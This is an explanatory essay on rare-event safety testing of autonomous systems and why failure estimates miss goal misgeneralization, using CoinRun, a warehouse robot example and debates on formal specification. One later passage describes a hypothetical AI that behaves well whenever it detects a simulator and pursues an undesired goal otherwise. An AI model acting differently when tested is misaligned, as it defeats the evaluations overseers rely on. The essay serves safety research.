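# Failure predicates and the competent pursuit of unintended goals

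## How rare-event tests score an agent, and what goal misgeneralization is

Rare-event testing methods check the safety of machines that seldom fail. Engineers run the machine in a simulator, search for runs in which something goes badly wrong, and estimate how probable those runs are in ordinary use. Aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars are typical applications, because a crash is easy to recognize and so rare that ordinary operation might take millions of miles to produce one. Researchers have since applied the same methods to trained agents, which are programs that have learned from experience how to choose actions in an environment.

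A trained agent can stay skilful while pursuing a goal that nobody intended, a fault that researchers call goal misgeneralization. This fault has little to do with crashing, so whether a rare-event test detects it depends on what the test counts as a failure, which a person decides before the first simulation runs.

### What goes into a test

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace an older collision avoidance system. ACAS X monitors the traffic around an aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes tests of ACAS X prototypes in simulated encounters. Each encounter yields a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from one run. It includes where the aircraft were in each second, how fast they climbed or turned, what advice the system gave and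 how the pilots responded.

Some trajectories are far more probable than others. The nominal distribution is the tester's assumption about this, namely the probabilities of the situations and disturbances that the system will meet in use. A disturbance is anything random that acts on the run, such as wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other people. In the tests of ACAS X the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, and for encounters between two aircraft their probabilities came from a statistical model of radar records from the whole national airspace. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ as a product:

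$$p(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} D_t\,O_t\,\pi_t\,S_t$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. Each step $t$ then adds four factors, each conditional on what has happened so far: the probability $D_t$ of the disturbance $x_t$, the probability $O_t$ of what the system observes, the probability $\pi_t$ of the system's action, and the probability $S_t$ of the state that follows. The factor $\pi_t$ depends on the policy of the system under test, which is the rule that turns observations into actions. The tester keeps the policy fixed and varies the disturbances.

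Finally, a test needs a failure predicate, a rule fixed before testing that marks each trajectory as failed or not failed. For ACAS X, a trajectory failed if it contained a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft being closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Notation differs between papers. Lee and colleagues define a set $E$ of failure states. Delecki and colleagues compute a number for the whole trajectory and declare a failure when it reaches a threshold. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), which tested trained agents at the AI laboratory DeepMind, uses a variable that is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. All three can be written as a function $F$ of the trajectory $\tau$, with $F(\tau)=1$ if the trajectory failed and $F(\tau)=0$ otherwise.

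*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lays out a procedure for the field, and writing that rule is its first step. The survey separates safety properties, which state that a bad event will not occur, from liveness properties, which state that a good event will eventually occur. A single recorded run can refute a safety property, but no finite run can refute the claim that a car will eventually reach its destination, because the car might still be on its way. A tester who cares about arrival therefore has to add a deadline. One of the survey's examples, written in temporal logic, requires the distance to the goal to fall below 10 feet within 100 seconds.

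The survey defines safety validation more narrowly than validation in general. Validation checks that a system fulfils its intended purpose where it operates, while safety validation checks that it keeps to a safety property. The two are similar for collision avoidance, but they still differ. A system that ordered evasive manoeuvres at every distant blip might record very few near-collisions, but pilots would hate it. The official comparison of ACAS X with its predecessor therefore used several measures. With ACAS X, the probability of a near mid-air collision fell by about a fifth, from 2.2 to 1.7 in 10,000, on a set of almost six million simulated encounters, and the number of alerts fell by about half on a different set. The near-collision predicate captures only the first improvement.

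### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability. Failure probability estimation asks how often the system will fail in use, which is the average of the predicate over the nominal distribution:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\,[F(\tau)]$$

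*Algorithms for Validation*, a current textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, still divides failure analysis by sampling into two main kinds, falsification and failure probability estimation. All three tasks take $F$ as given rather than deriving it.

### Adaptive stress testing

A tester who wants a failure can nearly always get one. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment: the collision is real, no driver could have avoided it, and it tells an engineer very little. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore searches for the most probable failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state the problem for a given simulator and a given failure set $E$. With $x_t$ again for the disturbances, it reads:

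$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T} P(s_0,x_0,\dots,s_T,x_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E$$

The usual solver is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Here the learner plays the environment. It picks a disturbance, the simulator moves on one step, and the learner receives a reward. In the version of Lee and colleagues the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in } E\\ -d & \text{if the run ends outside } E\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every step before the end}\end{cases}$$

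The learner receives a bonus $R_E$ for reaching a failure. If the run ends without one, it receives a penalty based on the miss distance $d$, such as the closest that two aircraft came to each other. The logarithm penalizes improbable disturbances. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum over a run measures how probable the whole sequence was. If the bonus is large enough, the learner first finds a sequence that reaches $E$ and then searches for a more probable one. The reward does not depend on how severe the failure is.

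The distance penalty is optional, but it speeds up the search considerably, because most early runs contain no failure and the penalty gives the learner a way to rank them. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A run without a collision received a penalty of 100,000 plus 10,000 for each unit of distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Early in training, this led the learner to move the simulated pedestrian towards the car.

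The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters with ACAS X. In one of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot takes to respond to the first advice. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb. A later reversal of the advice could not resolve the conflict, and the near-collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. In the other 82 encounters, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

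These tests take $E$ as an input. Koren and colleagues require the simulator to indicate after each step whether the new state lies in $E$, and they set up three problems this way. For a cart that balances a pole, $E$ contains the states in which the pole tilts too far or the cart rolls too far. For a crosswalk it contains collisions, and for aircraft, near mid-air collisions. The method would run just as well with a different set, and Lee and colleagues note that an event "can be arbitrarily defined". For example, Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, tested a variant of ACAS X for small drones with limits of 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. If two aircraft pass 200 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, that counts as a failure under the airliner rule but not under the drone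 rule.

Lee and colleagues also built a differential version of AST, which looks for cases where a new system fails and a baseline system does not. It applies the same $E$ to both systems, so its results still depend on $E$.

### From single failures to a probability

The simplest way to estimate $P_{\text{fail}}$ is to sample runs from the nominal distribution and take the fraction that failed. Delecki and colleagues note that a failure probability near one in a billion may require billions of samples. Uesato and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with a simulated humanoid trained to stand. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester sampling at random would need roughly 330,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, more than it was trained on.

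Importance sampling gets round this by drawing the runs from another distribution, $q$, under which failures are common, and then correcting for the exaggeration:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(\tau_i)\,\frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}$$

Suppose a failing run has a probability of one in a million under $p$ and one in a hundred under $q$. The simulations produce it 10,000 times too often, so the tester weights each occurrence by $p/q$, which is one ten-thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ gives a nonzero probability to every failing run that is possible under $p$. The best $q$ would produce only failing runs, in proportion to their probability under $p$, but constructing it requires knowing the failure probability that the tester wants to estimate.

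AST can help construct a workable substitute. Lipkis and Agogino trained an adversary with AST and built $q$ from the disturbances it chose, mixed with ordinary ones. They tested this on a toy runway problem with a known failure probability of $4.0\times10^{-13}$, where ten million ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no failures. Ten million samples from $q$ gave an estimate of $3.3\times10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.4\times10^{-13}$.

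Multilevel splitting breaks the path to a rare failure into stages. The tester simulates many encounters, keeps those in which the aircraft came closest, and makes slightly altered copies of them. The tester repeats this with a shorter distance each time until the runs that are kept are near-collisions. If a tenth of the runs are kept at each of six stages, the estimated probability of failure is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

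These corrections are sound, and they adjust only for how often failing runs appear in the simulations. A run with $F(\tau)=0$ adds nothing to the sum, whatever its weight.

### Losing the skill and losing the goal

The humanoid that falls over shows a failure of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with the competent pursuit of an unintended goal, using a single agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not initially know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as ably through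 a landscape full of obstacles. It kept receiving negative rewards, which it could observe, and scored worse than an agent that stood still would have.

The training reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by visiting the spheres in the right order. But as long as the partner was an expert, following it led to the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) name two conditions necessary for the fault. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak, meaning that almost any real task will meet them. Meeting them does not guarantee that the agent learns the proxy.

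Their definition makes the distinction precise. They write $R$ for the intended goal, expressed as a reward function, and compare two explanations of the agent's trajectories:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R'}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R')\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R'),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible goals $R'$. Each term multiplies a prior $\eta_{\text{agt}}$, the plausibility assigned to that goal in advance, by the probability of the trajectory if something were pursuing the goal. A popular choice makes this probability proportional to $\exp(R'(\tau))$, so that trajectories that achieve more of the goal are exponentially more likely. The right-hand sum runs over "devices", which are policies that do not optimize for anything. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment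 is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The standard example is an agent that learned to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When researchers move the coin, the agent ignores it and still runs to the right-hand end, so it earns little reward even though its movements are purposeful.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent was capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, through a prompt or some extra training, is enough to make it do the task well. Suppose a delivery robot that cannot climb stairs methodically tours the ground floor while its parcels are upstairs. Langosco and colleagues' definition could include this case, since the robot scores low and looks purposeful, but Shah and colleagues would class it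 as a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' definition also extends beyond reinforcement learning, and it does not require the model to represent a goal internally, as long as its behaviour performs some other task well.

One of Shah and colleagues' cases involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request from the user. Given $6+2$, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was, the user replied that it was 6, and the model correctly answered 8. The run counts as goal misgeneralization because they take the intended goal to be finding the expression's value while asking the user as few questions as possible. A predicate that marks only wrong answers would not flag it.

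Both definitions assume that someone can score the intended goal in the situation where the agent departs from it. "Test reward is low" is meaningful only if $R$ has a value in the test environment, and Shah and colleagues explicitly use a scoring function to specify the intended goal. The assumption holds in these experiments because the researchers built the environments and know which sphere comes next. In other settings, a designer may have a reliable score in training but no trustworthy score for an unfamiliar situation, and then can't apply either definition, even if $p_{\text{agt}}$ explains the agent's movements well. Search methods that look for high regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score, need the same scoring function.

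A score needs a threshold before it can serve as a failure predicate, and Langosco and colleagues' definition uses the word "low" without setting one. A tester who has $R$ can pick a threshold and mark every run that scores below it as failed, and AST can then search for the most likely failed run. In the world of the coloured spheres, the failed runs would include those in which the agent follows the wrong bot. If the set $E$ contained only collisions with obstacles, it would leave out any of those runs in which the agent avoided the obstacles.

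## Why the failure estimate does not move when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal

An agent that follows the wrong bot around the coloured spheres without hitting anything fails the task but does not change the collision rate. Probability theory explains why, and why running more simulations, or better-designed ones, does not help.

### Marked and unmarked runs

Let $E$ be the set of runs that the failure predicate marks as failed, and let $B$ be the set of all runs that the designers would call unacceptable if they saw and understood them. Membership of $B$ depends on the intended goal, which nobody may have written down. Every run in $B$ is either in $E$ or outside it, so

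$$P(B)=P(B\cap E)+P(B\cap E^{c})$$

where $E^{c}$ stands for the unmarked runs. If every marked run is unacceptable, which is a fair assumption for collisions, the first term on the right equals $P(E)$.

All three tasks that Corso and colleagues distinguish concern $E$ alone, and one of them, failure probability estimation, gives $P(E)$. Knowing $P(E)$ tells a tester only that the second term is at most $1-P(E)$. If $P(E)$ is one in a billion, $P(B)$ could therefore be anywhere from one in a billion to one.

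More samples do not narrow that range. With $N$ ordinary runs the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{P(E)(1-P(E))/N}$, so a hundred times as many runs make the estimate ten times as precise, but it still converges to $P(E)$. Importance sampling converges to the same value with fewer runs. Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to be within a factor of three of their humanoid's true probability of falling, 95 per cent of the time. Importance sampling needed 15,000 and ordinary sampling needed 510,000. If the designers had also wanted the humanoid to face a particular way, neither method would have detected whether it did.

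### A delivery robot

In this invented example, a robot carries parcels through a warehouse and should put each one on the shelf named on its label. During training that shelf was always blue, and the robot learned to go to the blue shelf instead of the one named on the label. In use, it meets dense traffic in 1 per cent of runs and collides in 10 per cent of those. It never collides in light traffic. In 5 per cent of runs, independently of the traffic, someone has swapped the shelf colours, so the blue shelf is the wrong one. The failure predicate marks collisions, and a collision ends the run.

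$$\begin{aligned}P(E)&=0.01\times0.1=0.001\\ P(B\cap E^{c})&=0.05\times(1-0.001)=0.04995\\ P(B)&=0.001+0.04995=0.05095\end{aligned}$$

A million runs would include about 1,000 collisions, 949,050 correct deliveries and 49,950 collision-free deliveries to the wrong shelf. The tester would report a failure rate of 0.00100, give or take 0.00003, which is accurate for collisions. The rate of unacceptable runs, counting both collisions and wrong-shelf deliveries, is about 51 times as high.

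Making the robot more skilful widens the gap between the reported failure rate and the share of wrong deliveries. If engineers improve its steering until it never collides, the reported failure rate drops to zero, but the share of wrong deliveries rises from 4.995 to 5 per cent because the robot now completes the few wrong deliveries that collisions used to interrupt.

The estimate can also mislead someone choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues proposed using their method for this and tested it on 50 versions of the humanoid. Ordinary sampling recorded no falls for 36 of them, leaving them tied, while the estimator quickly eliminated the weak ones and picked one that was more than three times as robust. This is useful if falling is all that matters. But a second warehouse robot might read labels correctly and collide 15 per cent of the time in dense traffic. Its collision rate would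 be 0.0015, so it would rank below the robot that goes to the blue shelf, even though that robot's rate of unacceptable runs is 34 times as high.

### How a better search can hide the problem

Someone who watched ordinary runs of the delivery robot would probably catch the fault. About one run in twenty ends at the wrong shelf, so 60 randomly chosen runs have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The viewer would have to compare the label with the shelf, but would not need to have thought of shelf colours beforehand. Rare-event methods reduce the chance of seeing such a run because they are designed to avoid simulating runs without a collision.

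How much they reduce it depends on the sampler. Uesato and colleagues train a predictor that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from given starting conditions, and then start more of the test episodes from risky conditions. With a perfect predictor, every simulated warehouse run would take place in dense traffic. Nine in ten runs would still end in a delivery, and 4.5 per cent of all runs would be wrong deliveries, which an attentive viewer could notice. The theoretically best sampler for estimating $P(E)$ draws only runs that fail.

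Delecki and colleagues favour methods that characterize the whole distribution of failures, because falsification tends to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples step by step, to produce failing runs in their natural proportions. The model matched the true distribution of failures more accurately than the baseline methods on five test problems, the largest of which had 1,200 dimensions. Sampling failures this way is the right goal for someone debugging collisions. But if the method worked perfectly on the warehouse, every run it produced would end in a collision, and a judge (a person or a model that reads whole runs and decides whether they were acceptable) would never see a completed delivery. The shelves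 would be swapped in one run in twenty, and a judge might just notice that the robot was heading the wrong way when it crashed.

AST removes even that hint, because it searches for the most probable collision. If the routes to the two shelves are equally risky, every collision with swapped shelves has a counterpart with unswapped shelves that is $0.95/0.05=19$ times as likely. Choosing the swap lowers the learner's AST reward by the logarithm of 19, or about 2.9, without bringing a collision closer. The learner therefore doesn't swap the shelves, and the search omits the condition that would reveal the robot's goal. The learner would choose the swap only if it made a collision enough easier to arrange to outweigh the factor of 19.

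In their crosswalk tests, Koren and Kochenderfer drew the starting conditions of each run at random and let the learner choose only what happened afterwards, in training batches of 1,000 runs. If shelf colour were a starting condition drawn at its natural rate, about 50 runs in each batch would have swapped shelves. But their reward depends only on collisions and disturbances, so the learner would earn the same for a parcel on the wrong shelf as for one on the right shelf. As the learner got better at causing collisions, completed deliveries to either shelf would become scarce.

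### CoinRun

The standard example of goal misgeneralization is an agent that runs past a moved coin in CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to collect a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin brings a reward. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want.

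Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin next to the wall at the right end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

The researchers measured capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was typically at the end. An agent failed in this way if it died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end. They measured goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins, counting the agents that missed the coin but reached the end. A rare-event test that treated death as the failure would miss the agents that got stuck and all cases of goal misgeneralization.

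An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by chance, so the researchers measured how often it would have collected an invisible coin as a baseline. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline implied, which may mean that seeing the coin influenced them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins. Both results imply that the agents collected most of their coins by chance.

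*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company Aligned AI, reports how often a standard agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 50,000 test levels where its position was random.

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE agent | 65.42% |
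| ACE agent | 71.70% |

It is implausible that the agent's 59 per cent success rate reflects a clumsy pursuit of the coin, since 200 million steps of training put it less than four percentage points above the random program. Over 50,000 levels that difference is too big to be sampling noise, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it comes from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. They also show the standard agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

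ACE is the company's proprietary algorithm. It collected images from 50 of the new levels, without any reward, and inferred two candidate goals that fitted the training data, in effect going right and getting the coin. The prudent agent pursued the average of the two. For the full version, a person chose between them by looking at two pictures. That choice improved the result by another six points, although the agent still missed the coin on 28 per cent of levels. The developers reported these results themselves and scored them differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

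The standard agent's goal is also harder to pin down than "the end of the level". When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving right through it all 114 times it got there. Their agents also contain a critic, which predicts future reward and helps train the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. An engineer who used a drop in the critic's prediction as an alarm would get no warning that the agent was finishing a level without the coin.

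In all these experiments the researchers created the unintended goal themselves by always putting the coin in the same place, so the experiments do not show how often the fault arises by itself. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives better evidence that trained agents tend to stay purposeful in unfamiliar surroundings. The researchers trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Training had never required the agents to choose between such pairs. Even so, when the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice for 89.73 per cent of the pairs held back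 from the fitting. A predicate that counted as failures only the runs in which an agent reached neither object would be a reasonable test of skill, but it would give the same result whichever object the agent preferred.

### One run, three predicates

How badly the CoinRun agent seems to perform depends on the scoring rule. For a level with the coin in the middle, a tester might plausibly use any of three rules: the run fails if the character dies, if it does not reach the end of the level, or if it does not get the coin.

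| What happens | "Dies" | "Fails to reach the end" | "Misses the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character hits a monster before the coin | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| It gets stuck before the coin until time runs out | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| It jumps over the coin and reaches the end | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| It collects the coin, which ends the level | Passed | Failed | Passed |

The third row describes the misgeneralizing agent's typical behaviour, and only the rule about the coin counts it as a failure. Under that rule, the standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues has a failure rate of about 41 per cent, which is high enough to detect without a rare-event method.

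The fourth row has a different problem. Collecting the coin ends the level, so an agent that does what the designers wanted never reaches the end, and the rule marks its run as failed. Here $E$ contains acceptable runs, so $P(E)$ is no longer even a lower bound on $P(B)$, and a tester using this rule would prefer the agent with the wrong goal. The rule works on the original levels because the coin is at the far right, where reaching the end also means getting the coin. A tester who still uses it after the coin has moved makes the same mistake as the agent, treating reaching the end as the goal.

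Deaths and stalls can reflect an agent's goal as well as its skill. On one level, Armstrong and colleagues found that the standard agent got stuck on the left, where monsters blocked the way to the right. The ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, since the monsters no longer mattered once it had the reward. The standard agent's stall would count as a capability failure, although it happened partly because of where the agent was trying to go.

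### Three ways for the fault to stay hidden

A low failure estimate can coexist with an unintended goal for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

One reason the estimate does not move is that the bad outcome occurs in the tests but nobody scores it. The simulated runs include the wrong deliveries, as well as the missed coins that a tester overlooks by counting only deaths. The tester already has the evidence but lacks a rule or judge that can tell a wrong delivery from a right one, and either requires some knowledge of the intended goal.

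Another is that the tests contain no distinguishing situation, meaning one in which the intended and the unintended goal call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. They call each possible set-up of an environment a level $\theta$, and write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the average score that a policy $\pi$ achieves there on goal $R$. With $R$ as the intended goal and $\tilde R$ as the unintended one, a level is non-distinguishing if

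$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

In some levels, every policy that is best for the unintended goal is also best for the intended one. A warehouse in which the addressed shelf is blue is an example. A level is distinguishing, by a margin $C$, if some policy that is best for the unintended goal scores more than $C$ below the best possible score on the intended one.

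Training can provably leave the fault in place even when it includes some distinguishing levels. Scale all scores to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing and $\beta$ the share in later use. Since training is never perfect, suppose it can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average training score. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one of those policies pursues the unintended goal perfectly in later use and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the intended goal there. This result shows that training could produce such a policy, but not how likely it is to do so.

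Similar arithmetic applies to testing. A policy that does as well as possible on every non-distinguishing level can lose at most $\alpha$ on average, where $\alpha$ is now the share of distinguishing levels in the test, so even a tester who measures the intended goal perfectly would see only a small shortfall. If one level in a thousand is distinguishing, a test of 1,000 levels has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Testing more levels helps as long as $\alpha$ is above zero and the tester scores the intended goal. On the original CoinRun levels $\alpha$ is zero, so testing more of them would not help.

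Tests can be too short to include situations that distinguish the intended goal from an unintended one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in runs of 25 steps to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also collect shields for protection, which were nearly always worth having because monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Running more 25-step tests would not have shown this clearly.

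Adding the missing situations to training can work well. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position over only the last fifth of the level, and their agents learned to find it anywhere. A similar change was less effective in a maze game where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

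All these researchers knew what to vary because they had planted the unintended goal. Without that knowledge, it is hard to guess which feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour rather than shape, going to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour to their agents. A tester who had read only one of these papers might well vary the wrong feature.

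A test can lack both the situation that would reveal a failure and the rule that would count it. Suppose the simulated warehouse never swaps its shelves and the predicate marks only collisions. Adding just the swaps or just a rule about addresses leaves the estimate at 0.001, while adding both raises it to 0.051.

Even then, the estimate may be wrong if the agent behaves well only when someone is testing it. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical AI systems that act identically throughout training. One does the task as its designers intended. The other pursues an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. A delivery robot of the second kind would read the labels whenever it detected a simulator and head for the blue shelf in the real warehouse, so the tester could swap the shelves, check every address and still measure 0.001.

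The absence of a test could also count as a distinguishing situation, but varying the traffic and the shelf colours will not produce it. Importance sampling does not correct for it either. The agent's action probabilities $\pi_t$ appear in both $p$ and $q$, so they cancel in the weight $p/q$, but this cancellation is valid only if the agent would act in the warehouse as it does in the simulator.

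## Five answers to whether such an agent can be detected

The delivery robot's fault can stay hidden because nobody scores the shelf, because no test swaps the shelf colours, or because the robot reads labels only when it detects a test. Researchers disagree about which of these problems a tester can solve, and how. Some write about unintended goals directly. Others work on aircraft, cars or robot arms, and their answers follow from how they define a failure.

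### Narrow the claim

Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of the stated specification. They call a system safe if an adequate search finds no failure, or if the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. On this view, the warehouse estimate of 0.001 is correct but doesn't measure deliveries, so anyone who cares about the shelves needs another test. Pezze and Young's software-testing textbook likewise distinguishes meeting users' real needs from conforming to a written specification.

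Sticking to a stated property has practical advantages. Corso and colleagues accept that a tester could use natural language or human preferences instead, and call both highly expressive. But a formal language reduces ambiguity and lets a computer score a run. If the property is a formula in temporal logic, a program can calculate the run's robustness, a number that is large when the run satisfies the formula by a wide margin, close to zero when it nearly violates it, and negative when it does. A search can then look for runs that lower this number. It can't do so for a requirement like "an acceptable delivery" until someone defines "acceptable".

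This answer stops readers from inferring too much when nobody scored the bad outcome or no test could have produced it, but it does not detect a hidden goal in any of the three cases. If the agent drives more carefully in the simulator than in use, even the narrow claim about collisions may be wrong.

### Write a fuller specification

Someone who works in formal specification would say the warehouse predicate required too little. It should also have required the parcel to reach the addressed shelf, and perhaps forbidden side effects such as blocking an aisle. The wrong deliveries would then count as failures, and the existing search and estimation methods would work on them.

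The most ambitious programme of this kind is guaranteed safe AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes as an alternative to relying on tests. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. In the paper, "safety" covers the most important requirements of correct behaviour, so a rule about shelves would qualify.

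They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures and results carry over only to similar conditions. A driverless car might cover a million miles without a test driver intervening, but if other drivers later become more aggressive around such cars, that record may no longer indicate how safe the car is. A proof, by contrast, would apply to every situation the world model allows. For the delivery robot, that could include swapped shelves and a real warehouse with no sign of a test, so a successful proof would cover all three cases.

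Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing the specification is hard. They rank approaches from Level 0, with no specification, to Level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at Level 3. Engineers routinely write such rules for collision avoidance, but a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to write, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. A simpler proxy might track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it when a system optimizes for the proxy.

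They suggest two ways to make the task easier. One is to specify the behaviour of the whole system, since it may be possible to define safe driving even if nobody can define correct object recognition. The other is to have AI systems propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two candidates differ. For example, "go to the blue shelf" and "go to the addressed shelf" would differ in a warehouse where the shelves had been swapped.

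Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the programme moves the problem without solving it, because the developer must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

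In reply to the general objection, Dalrymple and colleagues say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $n=1000$, this lower bound is only 37 per cent. The formula doesn't account for errors in the specification, such as a missing rule about shelves.

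A probabilistic version also depends on its specification. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) accepts many definitions of harm, but it requires a binary variable $H$ that equals 1 when harm occurs. Like the failure predicate $F$, $H$ has to be supplied.

Such guarantees are also not yet possible for the most advanced AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme that Dalrymple led, now expects to begin with applications in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Some security requirements are comparatively easy to state, for example that nobody can log in to a machine without the correct credentials.

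A less ambitious approach is to start with a partial specification and keep adding to it. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) defends this approach from experience with driverless vehicles, though Hollander's company, Foretellix, sells tools for it. He defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In one real case, a stationary delivery robot blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. Hollander recommends combining many kinds of variation in simulation, looking for problems, generalizing from each one and extending the checks.

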